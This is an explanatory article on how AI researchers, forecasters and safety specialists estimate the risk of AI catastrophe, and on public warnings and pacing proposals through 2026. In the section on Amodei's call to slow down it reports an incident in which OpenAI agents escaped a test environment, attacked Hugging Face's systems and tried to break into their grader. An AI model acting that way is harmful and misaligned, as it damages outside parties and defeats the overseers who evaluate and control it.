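In all three AI Impacts surveys, AI researchers' median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe was 5%, even though in 2023 they expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) much sooner than before. Other groups have given medians ranging from well under 1% to 30%. Part of that range is real disagreement, and the rest comes from differences in what each question counted as a catastrophe, how people had to answer, and who took part.

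### What AI Impacts asked

All respondents received a general question that assumes HLMI will exist. They divided 100% probability among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". From 2022, AI Impacts also gave each respondent one of several shorter questions at random. One asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Another asked for the probability of the same outcome resulting from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". A question added in 2023 repeated the one about AI advances but limited it to "within the next 100 years".

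| What the question asked about | Median 2016 | Median 2022 | Median 2023 | Gave at least 10% in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad outcome, assuming HLMI exists | 5% | 5% | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | not asked | 5% | 5% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from loss of control | not asked | 10% | 10% | 51% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances within 100 years | not asked | not asked | 5% | 41% |

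Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents in 2023 thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of this group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

The 10% estimate for extinction from loss of control is inconsistent with the lower estimate for extinction from AI advances in general, because losing control of AI is only one way those advances could cause extinction. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent.

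The 5% figure is also less constant than it appears in the table. In 2019, a different team asked a very similar question to researchers who had published at the two conferences AI Impacts used in 2016, and the median probability they gave for an extremely bad outcome was 2%.

### Why the median stayed at 5%

People usually answer these questions in round numbers, so the median can stay the same even when opinions change. On the general question in 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least 5% and 38% gave at least 10%. If most of those between 5% and 10% answered exactly 5%, another 11% of respondents could have raised their answers to 10% or more without changing the median. In 2022, 48% gave at least 10%, so a slightly higher share would have doubled the median to 10%. This probably also explains why the median was higher for loss of control, where the share who gave at least 10% was only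 four points higher than for AI advances in general, but was just over half.

Rounding could therefore hide a rise in concern, but it doesn't seem to have done so between 2022 and 2023, because the measures it affects less went down. The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. There is little sign of a rise over a longer period either. A decade earlier, the 29 most-cited authors in the Müller–Bostrom survey gave existential catastrophe a mean probability of 8%, although the survey's standard for HLMI was easier to meet.

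Another possible explanation is that most of the questions have no deadline. Someone who thinks HLMI has a 5% chance of ending in disaster can give that answer whether they expect HLMI in 2047 or 2060. Even a deadline might not make much difference. If this person raised their estimate of the chance that HLMI arrives by 2100 from 60% to 80%, and disaster would follow quickly, their estimate of the risk by 2100 would rise only from 3% to 4%.

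Expecting high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) sooner could still raise people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe, even when the question sets no deadline, if they thought faster progress was itself dangerous because it leaves less time for safety research. AI researchers were divided on this in 2023. When AI Impacts asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower rate and 39% a faster one. A group divided like this could expect HLMI much sooner without becoming more worried on average.

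The wider range of publication venues in 2023 explains less, since respondents from the original two venues gave similar answers about risk. The median also doesn't depend on people with a special interest in the subject, because respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5%, according to AI Impacts. However, each round surveyed a new sample, so some researchers may have become much more worried while less worried people joined the field.

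The lack of a deadline and disagreement about whether speed is dangerous together seem to be the best explanation for 2022 to 2023. They can't explain much about 2016 to 2022, because the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) barely moved in those years.

The median chance of disaster stayed the same between 2016 and 2022, but other answers changed. The median probability of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% to 10%. The share of researchers who wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. About a third wanted it to have "much more" priority in 2023, more than double the 2016 share, according to AI Impacts.

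### What the questions take for granted

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, was among the roughly 20,000 researchers invited to take the 2023 survey, but declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected especially to questions that required respondents to assume HLMI would be built, which not every researcher accepts, and thought that almost any answers to them could support alarming conclusions. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He complained that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how AI would cause it, what the AI would be able to do, or when this would happen.

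Dietterich's objection applies to the general question, which asks respondents to assume that HLMI will exist. The shorter questions don't, so a respondent who thought HLMI impossible could have answered 0%. The medians for these questions were still 5% or 10%, so the assumption can't explain the 5%. Asking about extinction may itself suggest to people that it is a serious possibility, and the survey can't measure how large this effect is.

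Van Erven's complaint is harder to answer, because two people who both say 5% may be imagining different things, such as a system that seizes power, a war fought with AI weapons, or a gradual loss of human influence. AI Impacts concedes that it isn't entirely clear what its respondents have in mind, and that some mentioned risks other than extinction in their written comments. Many also seem to have doubted one of the best-known mechanisms. When Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 how likely it was that some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits by 2043, taking actions to gain power was the only trait with a median answer below 50%.

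AI Impacts reports that 97% of respondents answered a version of one type of extinction question and 95% answered a version of the other. Some critics also claimed that only a handful of people had answered these questions, but they misunderstood the survey's design. Each respondent saw only one of the shorter questions, so the number answering any one of them looks low. AI Impacts also calculated that the medians would still have been 5% in a worst case where the least worried 5% had dropped out before the end and the least worried 5% of the rest had skipped the question.

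This reply settles how many people answered, but not how reliable their answers are. Dietterich doubted that most of them were doing a careful risk analysis, and nobody asked them to justify their numbers. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, defends them on the narrower grounds that even rough guesses can disprove the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. The answers do disprove that claim, but it would be a mistake to treat the 5% as a measurement of the risk itself.

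### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 addressed some of these objections. Its participants had precise definitions and had to explain their forecasts in writing. A "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" included a fall in the population to below 5,000. Participants revised their individual forecasts while working in teams, and each team summarized its members' main arguments in writing.

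The organisers used "reciprocal scoring" for all questions about dates after 2030, because nobody can score forecasts for 2100 in time to reward them. Each participant also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and scored better the closer these predictions were to the groups' actual answers. The idea is that someone who understands the other side well enough to predict its answers has probably considered its arguments.

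Hadshar, who wrote up the results on AI with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the median forecasts of the superforecasters and of the AI experts:

| By the end of | AI catastrophe, superforecasters | AI catastrophe, AI experts | Extinction from AI, superforecasters | Extinction from AI, AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 0.03% | 1.1% |
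| 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |

The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. The exact ratio is very uncertain because only 29 AI experts answered. According to Grace and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval for the AI experts' median runs from 0.49% to 10%, while the superforecasters' runs from 0.10% to 0.75%. Individual answers differed far more than the medians. Leaving out seven people who answered zero, the middle 90% of answers ran from about one in a million to 37%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that months of discussion barely changed either group's forecasts.

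Even if AI experts exaggerate the importance of their own subject, that can't fully explain the gap, because specialists in nuclear weapons and biological risks gave extinction from AI a median probability of 2%, much closer to the AI experts' answer than to the superforecasters'. The two groups of experts may have given similar answers partly because they share a social circle. In the tournament, 42% of experts but only 9% of superforecasters had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to look for the best ways to help others and has long treated AI as a major danger.

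Both groups thought AI much less likely to kill everyone than to kill a tenth of humanity. One argument in the teams' summaries was that millions of people live in remote places, where killing them would take an AI great effort for little gain. At the 2008 Oxford conference, by contrast, respondents' median estimate was the same for a billion deaths as for extinction.

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. When asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, both the superforecasters and the experts gave AI the largest share.

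### Do the better forecasters see less risk?

Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of extinction risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares the top and bottom fifths of each group on this skill. Among superforecasters, the top fifth put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, compared with 7% for the bottom fifth. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. If predicting others well is a sign of good judgement, this is evidence for the lower estimates.

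Another possible explanation is that people often assume others think as they do. Somebody with an unusually high estimate will therefore tend to guess too high for everyone else and score badly, whether or not their own estimate is right. Hadshar also points out that the superforecasters outscored the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, a small group whose members had often discussed forecasts with one another. The top fifth of the AI experts was just five people. Accuracy on short-run questions doesn't help to choose between the groups either, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between that accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

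After the tournament, a survey asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070 and then estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. The superforecasters who replied gave 1%, compared with the 0.225% they had given for extinction from AI without that assumption. The AI experts went from 2% to 6%. This suggests that part of the superforecasters' low estimate came from doubt that AGI would arrive in time. However, the tournament's question named AI as the cause of extinction, and the later one, as Hadshar quotes it, did not. The superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes was already 1%, so some of the apparent increase may come from the change in wording.

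### Percentages and odds

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first AI Impacts survey, reports framing effects in every question that asked for a forecast. But the Forecasting Research Institute found the largest framing effect on this subject in a test it ran alongside the tournament, using members of the public instead of experts or superforecasters.

The institute asked 912 college graduates how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. When they answered in percentages, their median estimate was 2%, close to the experts' 3%. The institute then surveyed people from the same sample again, this time asking them to answer in the form "1 in X". It first showed them ten examples of known odds, such as 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails and 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning over a lifetime. Their median estimate was now 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000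 times lower than 2%.

The test changed both the form of the answer and the list of examples, so it can't show which mattered more. A person choosing a percentage tends to think of whole numbers between 0 and 100, and even 1% may be far more than they mean. Someone who has just read about lightning and the odds of a newborn becoming president may instead be drawn towards odds of one in millions. There is no reason to assume that the lower answer is more sincere. The test does show that many of these people had no stable probability in mind before somebody asked for one.

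AI Impacts gives some good reasons to doubt that the AI researchers' 5% could similarly mean one in a million. A person who wants to express a tiny chance in whole percentages would naturally write 0% or 1%, so it is hard to see why they would write 5%. Many respondents also gave 10%, 20% or more, and these can't all be attempts to express a tiny chance. Finally, respondents who had thought a lot about the social impacts of very advanced AI gave similar or somewhat higher answers, even though they had had more time to notice an absurd figure.

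AI researchers are also more used to probabilities than most college graduates. But expertise in machine learning doesn't give them practice at estimating rare events, and AI Impacts knew of no other test that had found an effect this large. Giving AI researchers the same two forms of the question would be inexpensive and would show how much their 5% estimate depends on the wording. Until then, comparisons between groups that answered the same form are more trustworthy than any single number.

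### What faster progress would do to the risk

In its ninth survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, LEAP used the tournament's threshold of more than 10% of people dying within five years. It asked for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe of this size if progress up to 2030 is slow, leaving AI as a capable assistant to human workers, or rapid, with AI at least matching the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians for the experts:

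| AI-related catastrophe by | If progress to 2030 is slow | If progress to 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Both the optimists and the pessimists on the panel wrote that faster progress is more dangerous because governments and society have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether an AI disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. The scenarios describe only the years to 2030, so the 2% in the slow case includes the danger from powerful AI that arrives later in the century.

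If AI progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% and attributes about two-thirds of that risk to AI. If progress is slow, AI's share of the risk is roughly 30%.

An expert who gave both median answers for 2100, and an answer between them for moderate progress, would put the overall chance of an AI catastrophe at between 2% and 10%. In 2022, the tournament's AI experts put it at 12%. The difference probably reflects who answered rather than a decline in concern during four years of fast progress. LEAP's experts include many economists and policy specialists, while the tournament had only 30 AI experts, recruited for a project about existential risk.

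Superforecasters can be as worried as experts about smaller but still serious AI disasters. LEAP also collected forecasts on an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert put the chance of one by 2050 at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70%, and the general public at 35%. In the tournament, superforecasters' doubts had been about whether the harm would reach a large part of humanity.

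### AI safety specialists

People who work on AI safety give far higher estimates. In May 2021, 44 people who worked on long-term AI risk answered a survey sent to about 117. They estimated the chance that the future would be "drastically less" valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. Their median estimate was 30% and their mean about 40%.

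In February 2026, the 59 safety leaders whose median date for AGI was 2033 also estimated the chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Their median estimate was 25% and their mean was 34%. Individual answers ranged from 5%, which is the usual median among AI researchers, to 95%.

The two surveys show only that specialists were very worried in both 2021 and 2026, with no sign of a large change. They don't show that specialists became less worried, because the questions differed. The 2021 question had no deadline, and it counted futures in which people are safe and comfortable but fall far short of what was possible, both of which raise the estimates. The 2026 question had a deadline, but it didn't specify AI as the cause, so it also covered nuclear war and pandemics.

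Small differences in who replies can also shift these medians a lot. In 2021, five of the 27 respondents who named an employer worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The median for those five was 70%, and the median for the other 22 was 26%. A separate survey of 75 researchers from about the same time found a median of 10% for existential catastrophe due to AI. Only one of the 43 people who named an employer in that survey worked at the institute. The answer options may also have affected the result, because respondents chose from a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%.

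In 2026, respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to see more danger, but the link was weak, even among people who think about both questions for a living. The correlation was −0.25, which means that differences in dates account for about 6% of the variation in their risk estimates.

Several of them distinguished sharply between extinction and disempowerment. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another asked how much control most people have over their own lives even today. The 25% median covers both outcomes together, so it isn't an estimate of the chance that everyone dies.

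### Why so few researchers name extinction as their main worry

One survey of AI researchers seems to contradict this concern. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked 4,260 researchers an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers concerned existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%).

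The paper appeared in March 2026, but its survey took place in June and July 2024, less than a year after the last published AI Impacts survey. Its results therefore can't show how researchers reacted to the progress of 2025 and 2026. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the number of people who started the questionnaire. The answers they analysed came from about 4% of those invited, which is the response rate AI Impacts gave for this survey.

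The 3.4% depends partly on how the researchers sorted the answers. They put worries about alignment and control (whether AI does what people want and stays under their control) in a separate category with 4.0%, and disempowerment in another with 1.0%. All three categories cover either outcomes AI Impacts asks about or their causes. Their combined share is somewhat larger than 3.4% but still small. It is at most 8.4%, because one answer could fall into up to three categories.

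It is also compatible with a median of 5%, because the two surveys measured different things. If 100 researchers all thought AI had a 5% chance of causing extinction and a 90% chance of flooding the world with false information, and they worried most about what was most likely, none of them would name extinction. AI Impacts' own respondents showed a similar pattern. In 2023, 86% of those asked about the spread of false information said it deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any of the other ten scenarios.

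A third kind of survey question is whether an AI catastrophe is plausible. In a 2022 survey cited by Grace and colleagues, 36% of computational linguistics researchers agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Respondents could agree with this without considering it their main worry or assigning it any particular probability.

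O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for the probability of extinction, as AI Impacts does, treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and leaves them no room to describe the risks in their own terms. An open question does avoid prompting respondents to think of extinction. But O'Donovan and colleagues also conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. Their data make this doubtful, since 51% of respondents agreed that AGI, which the survey did not define, is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Of those who thought it inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not.

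The low figure raises the question of how seriously researchers take their own probabilities. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, far more than any plausible toll from fraud or misinformation, so anyone who believed it and ranked dangers by expected deaths would name extinction first. Most researchers apparently don't rank dangers that way. They may give less weight to harms that seem remote, feel that they can do nothing about them, or think mainly of disempowerment when they answer 5%. Or they may be so unsure of the 5% that it hardly affects what they worry about.

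## Who has warned in public since large language models, and what did they say?

Public warnings come from people who chose to give an opinion about extinction, while surveys also reach researchers who would never have volunteered one. Since 2023, the people warning in public have included two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, the heads of the leading AI companies and more than a thousand of those companies' employees. Most of them signed at least one of four statements, which made quite different demands.

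| When | What the signers asked for | Some of the signers |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | All AI labs should stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Bengio, Russell, Musk |
| May 2023 | The world should treat reducing the risk of extinction from AI as a priority | Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Hassabis, Amodei |
| October 2025 | Nobody should develop superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Hinton, Bengio, Russell |
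| July 2026 | The US government should support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development | Amodei and 1,170 other employees of AI companies |

The heads of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) and Anthropic (Dario Amodei) signed the May 2023 statement, which committed them to no specific action. None of them signed the calls for a pause or for a prohibition, either of which would have stopped part of their companies' work.

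### The six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute published the first statement on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released the language model GPT-4. The signers called for a public and verifiable halt to "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4", which governments should impose if the labs would not agree. During the pause, other AI research could continue, and labs and outside experts would write shared safety rules for independent auditors to check.

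The letter listed several dangers, including propaganda, lost jobs and nonhuman minds that might eventually replace people. More than 30,000 people signed it, and someone could sign while caring about only one of these dangers. Two MIT students, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, interviewed early signers for *Why They're Worried* (2023) and found that relatively few saw AI as a looming threat to humanity. Many were more concerned about companies racing to release products.

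People refused to sign for different reasons. Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little and argued in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. Yann LeCun, the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award, rejected its premise. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other critics of language models replied that talk of powerful future minds distracted from the harm companies were already doing. Hinton did not sign either, because he thought Chinese researchers would carry on if American ones stopped.

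No leading company paused. Musk, the most famous signer, had registered a new AI company, xAI, earlier the same month.

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying them for signs of danger, he argued, would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Andrew Ng had made a similar argument in 2015, that nobody could yet do useful work on the problem. But a pause could also have given governments time to write rules, however capable the models were.

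### How Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

Hinton left Google in May 2023 so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told *The New York Times* that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. He now expected it in 5 to 20 years, without much confidence.

Hinton had assumed for decades that neural networks would improve as researchers made them more like the brain. By early 2023 he suspected that digital networks already learned better than brains did, for two reasons. First, by his rough figures, a large language model has at most a trillion connections and a human brain has 100 trillion, yet the model stores far more facts than any person knows. Second, digital systems can share what they learn. If a thousand identical copies of a network are each trained on different books, a program can combine the changes to their weights and give every copy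 what all of them learned. People can pass on knowledge only slowly, by talking and writing.

These are reasons to expect powerful AI sooner. Hinton was already pessimistic about its consequences. In a 2015 *New Yorker* article, he said that he did not expect human-level AI before 2070, but also that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. His change of mind therefore seems to have been mainly about timing.

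Hinton has changed his estimates of the risk less than his timelines. In 2024 he gave a 10–20% chance that AI would cause human extinction within 30 years. He said his own estimate was above 50%, but that he quoted the lower figure to account for colleagues who disagreed. In September 2026 he told the BBC that 10% was a reasonable estimate, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). If he was still allowing for other people's opinions, these figures can't show how his own view has changed.

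Bengio, who had complained of "fear-mongering" in 2015, also changed his mind mainly because he came to expect human-level AI sooner. He told the US Senate in July 2023 that he and his colleagues had once thought it was decades or even centuries away. ChatGPT and then GPT-4 persuaded him that it might be only years away, and he came to think superhuman AI would very probably arrive within 5 to 20 years. That summer he put the chance of catastrophe at about 20%.

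In an August 2023 essay, Bengio asked why he had not worried earlier, given that he had known the arguments for years. He suspected that he had wanted to feel good about his work. This explanation is plausible, and it is a reason to give slightly less weight to other AI researchers' calm before 2023. In 2025 he started LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build AI with no goals of its own, partly to check the actions of other AI systems.

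Their changes of mind matter because the two knew the technology as well as anyone and were casting doubt on their own life's work. LeCun knew it equally well and saw the same progress, but he did not change his mind.

### One sentence on extinction

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the second statement on 30 May 2023. The signers said that the world should make it a "global priority" to reduce the chance that AI causes human extinction, and they ranked this danger with nuclear war and pandemics. Besides the company heads, they included Legg, Russell and Bill Gates.

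Dan Hendrycks, who led the center, said he had kept the statement short because a long list of proposed policies would have diluted the message. The short text let people who disagreed about policy sign together. It also means a signer might put the chance of extinction at 1% or 90%, and might want a treaty or just more research funding. Even so, "extinction" is much harder to explain away than the "potential pitfalls" in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 letter.

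LeCun and Ng did not sign. Ng said he could not see how AI would cause extinction, and that AI would be a large part of the solution to threats such as pandemics and climate change.

### From prohibition to pacing

By October 2025, the Future of Life Institute was calling for a prohibition on superintelligence; the table gives the two conditions for lifting it. The signers disagreed on what to call this, and Russell, who was one of them, said it was not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, dismissed the statement as too vague to turn into policy. Ball later became OpenAI's head of strategic futures, and in September 2026, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted an essay in which he warned that a "genuine loss of control event" was entirely possible unless people acted.

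In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the proposal's six writers, including the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, thought people could slow superintelligence but not prevent it. They wanted slower research, more openness from AI labs, and power spread across more companies and countries.

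The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came out later the same month. The signers wrote that leading AI companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities might then grow faster than people could understand or control. They thought the world might need more time, but that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" that people would need in order to control the speed of automated AI development.

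The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but ACS, an Australian professional body for the technology industry, reported that they had "begged the US government to slow down AI development". Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, perhaps because the US government had recently restricted access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

The number of signers grew after publication. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported 1,134 on 28 July. The statement's own page later gave 1,171, and ACS reported over 1,250. The signers included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Google's vice president for AI safety and several of Anthropic's founders. Only employees of frontier AI companies could sign, so the absence of professors and politicians is not evidence that they disagreed with the statement.

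Seventy-six signers added personal comments, which show how differently they understood the same few sentences. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed to help establish "common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms", a reason compatible with thinking that nobody will ever need to slow down. Leo Gao of OpenAI, by contrast, saw a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and thought that humanity had to slow down to survive. Laura Weidinger of Google began with "If it's true that AI will be as transformational as electricity" and went on to discuss governance and the public interest. Christian Ryan of Anthropic described a US-supported effort as existential for the "liberties of the free world".

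### Coxon's resignation and the replies

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on 8 September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Coxon thought Anthropic was racing because it believed it was the only responsible lab.

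Tens of millions of people saw the posts. Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, described dozens of politicians around the world calling for new safety rules. Zeteo collected replies from current staff of AI companies. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Anna Wang, also of Anthropic, said Coxon's view was common among her peers there and at Google DeepMind, where she used to work. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI did not know what probability to give literal extinction, but thought humanity would be "quite lucky" to avoid all the bad outcomes at the current pace.

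Coxon had written about the end of the decade, little more than four years away, while Hubinger gave a probability for the next ten years. Hubinger could therefore agree with Coxon and still think most of the danger lay after 2030. Even so, his 10% chance of extinction within ten years is high. It is twice AI Impacts' median of 5%, which also includes permanent disempowerment and usually has no deadline.

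Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI models on human feedback, also backed Coxon's warning. He had taken the danger seriously for many years, and in 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. He now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). He gave no number for this risk, so it is unclear whether his estimate had risen since 2023.

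Later in September, the safety nonprofit Palisade Research published video testimonials from current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In one, DeepMind research scientist Neel Nanda gave at least a 10% chance of extinction and called this "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Staff also said that labs celebrated people who built new models more than those who urged caution. If so, worried colleagues had a reason to keep quiet, and more people may have been worried than spoke up. But Palisade sought people with concerns and Zeteo collected warnings, so their quotations can't show how common such views are.

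### Amodei's call to slow down

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). He wrote that AI companies must improve their models more slowly.

Amodei said that progress had become drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He also cited an incident in July, when a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that was grading them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group that was more capable but no better behaved might be able to take over the entire internet. He added that milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

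His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law is an obstacle.
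3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei stressed that slowing down would not mean stopping training. He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. Altman quickly agreed with the call to slow down.

Governments were reluctant to slow down. Three days before Amodei's essay, Axios quoted the US Treasury's objection to a pause: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". Two days after the essay, TechRadar reported in the headline of *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* that China called pacing a "Cold War tactic".

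Some people who shared Amodei's worries thought he was asking for too little. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and DeepMind, summed up the companies' version of pacing as "don't speed up a lot". He said the companies exaggerated how much of the danger was a coordination problem, meaning one that nobody can solve alone.

The strength of Irving's objection depends on how much one company could reduce the risk by slowing down alone. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if two companies race and 5% if both slow down. If one company could reduce the risk only to 19% by itself, waiting for an agreement is understandable. If it could reduce the risk to 10%, it could remove two-thirds of the avoidable danger, and "we need coordination" is a poor excuse. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, used game theory to analyse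 a similar choice, in which each party decides whether to start recursive self-improvement while another party faces the same decision. He also argued that people lack clear frameworks even for thinking about the likely outcomes.

OpenAI and Anthropic both launched new models in September, although OpenAI held back a more powerful one. On 18 November, the Future of Life Institute, which had called for a pause in 2023, criticised Anthropic, whose head was now calling for a slowdown. The institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) called the pursuit of AI that can build itself "breakneck".

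### What became of the 2009 panel

Eric Horvitz, who commissioned and co-chaired the AAAI panel, now warns publicly about the risk of extinction, but his view changed gradually. In *Rise of Concerns about AI* (2015), he and fellow panel member Thomas Dietterich wrote that an intelligence explosion conflicted with what was known about the limits that computational complexity places on learning and reasoning. This is a more specific reason for doubt than any in the panel's report. They conceded that self-improvement might still produce significant jumps in ability.

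In April 2023 Horvitz and 18 other current and former leaders of the AAAI published their own letter about AI's benefits and risks. In an interview soon afterwards, Horvitz said he would rather see more research than a six-month pause. He then signed the May statement on extinction. Ng, who had also been on the panel, refused to support the pause too, but he and Horvitz disagreed about whether extinction was a serious possibility.

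Dietterich, a panel member and former AAAI president, declined to take the 2023 AI Impacts survey because of how it was framed. Oren Etzioni, whose 2016 poll of AAAI fellows found almost nobody expecting superintelligence soon, was also on the panel. David Waltz died in 2012 and Margaret Boden in July 2025, so Boden could not sign the call for a prohibition that October. None of the first 20 signatories listed on *Pacing the Frontier* had been on the panel, but most panel members were university professors, who couldn't have signed it.

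Horvitz went furthest towards the warnings, while Ng, who had done as much as anyone on the panel to turn deep learning into products, rejected them. These cases don't suggest that progress generally persuaded the sceptics of 2009.

### What AI researchers in general want

Surveys can include researchers who have not signed any public statement. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on 7 November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

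Earlier surveys found less support for caution. In 2023, AI Impacts' respondents were almost evenly split between wanting slower and faster progress. In mid-2024, about four in ten of the researchers O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed opposed developing AI as fast as possible, and 29% favoured it, according to Tech Brew (2025).

Opinion may well have shifted towards slowing down, especially after the summer of 2026, but the three questions are too different to measure the size of any shift. A researcher who is happy with the current speed might oppose going as fast as possible without wanting anyone to slow down. "Slowing or stopping" also combines people who want a few months of extra testing with people who want the work to end. The results also depend on how the survey recruited its respondents, since an invitation that mentions catastrophic risk would attract people who worry about it.

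### Are the warnings marketing?

Ng made the best-known version of this charge in October 2023. He told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI, and that strict regulation would burden small competitors most. Hinton answered that his own case did not fit the theory, because he had left Google to speak freely.

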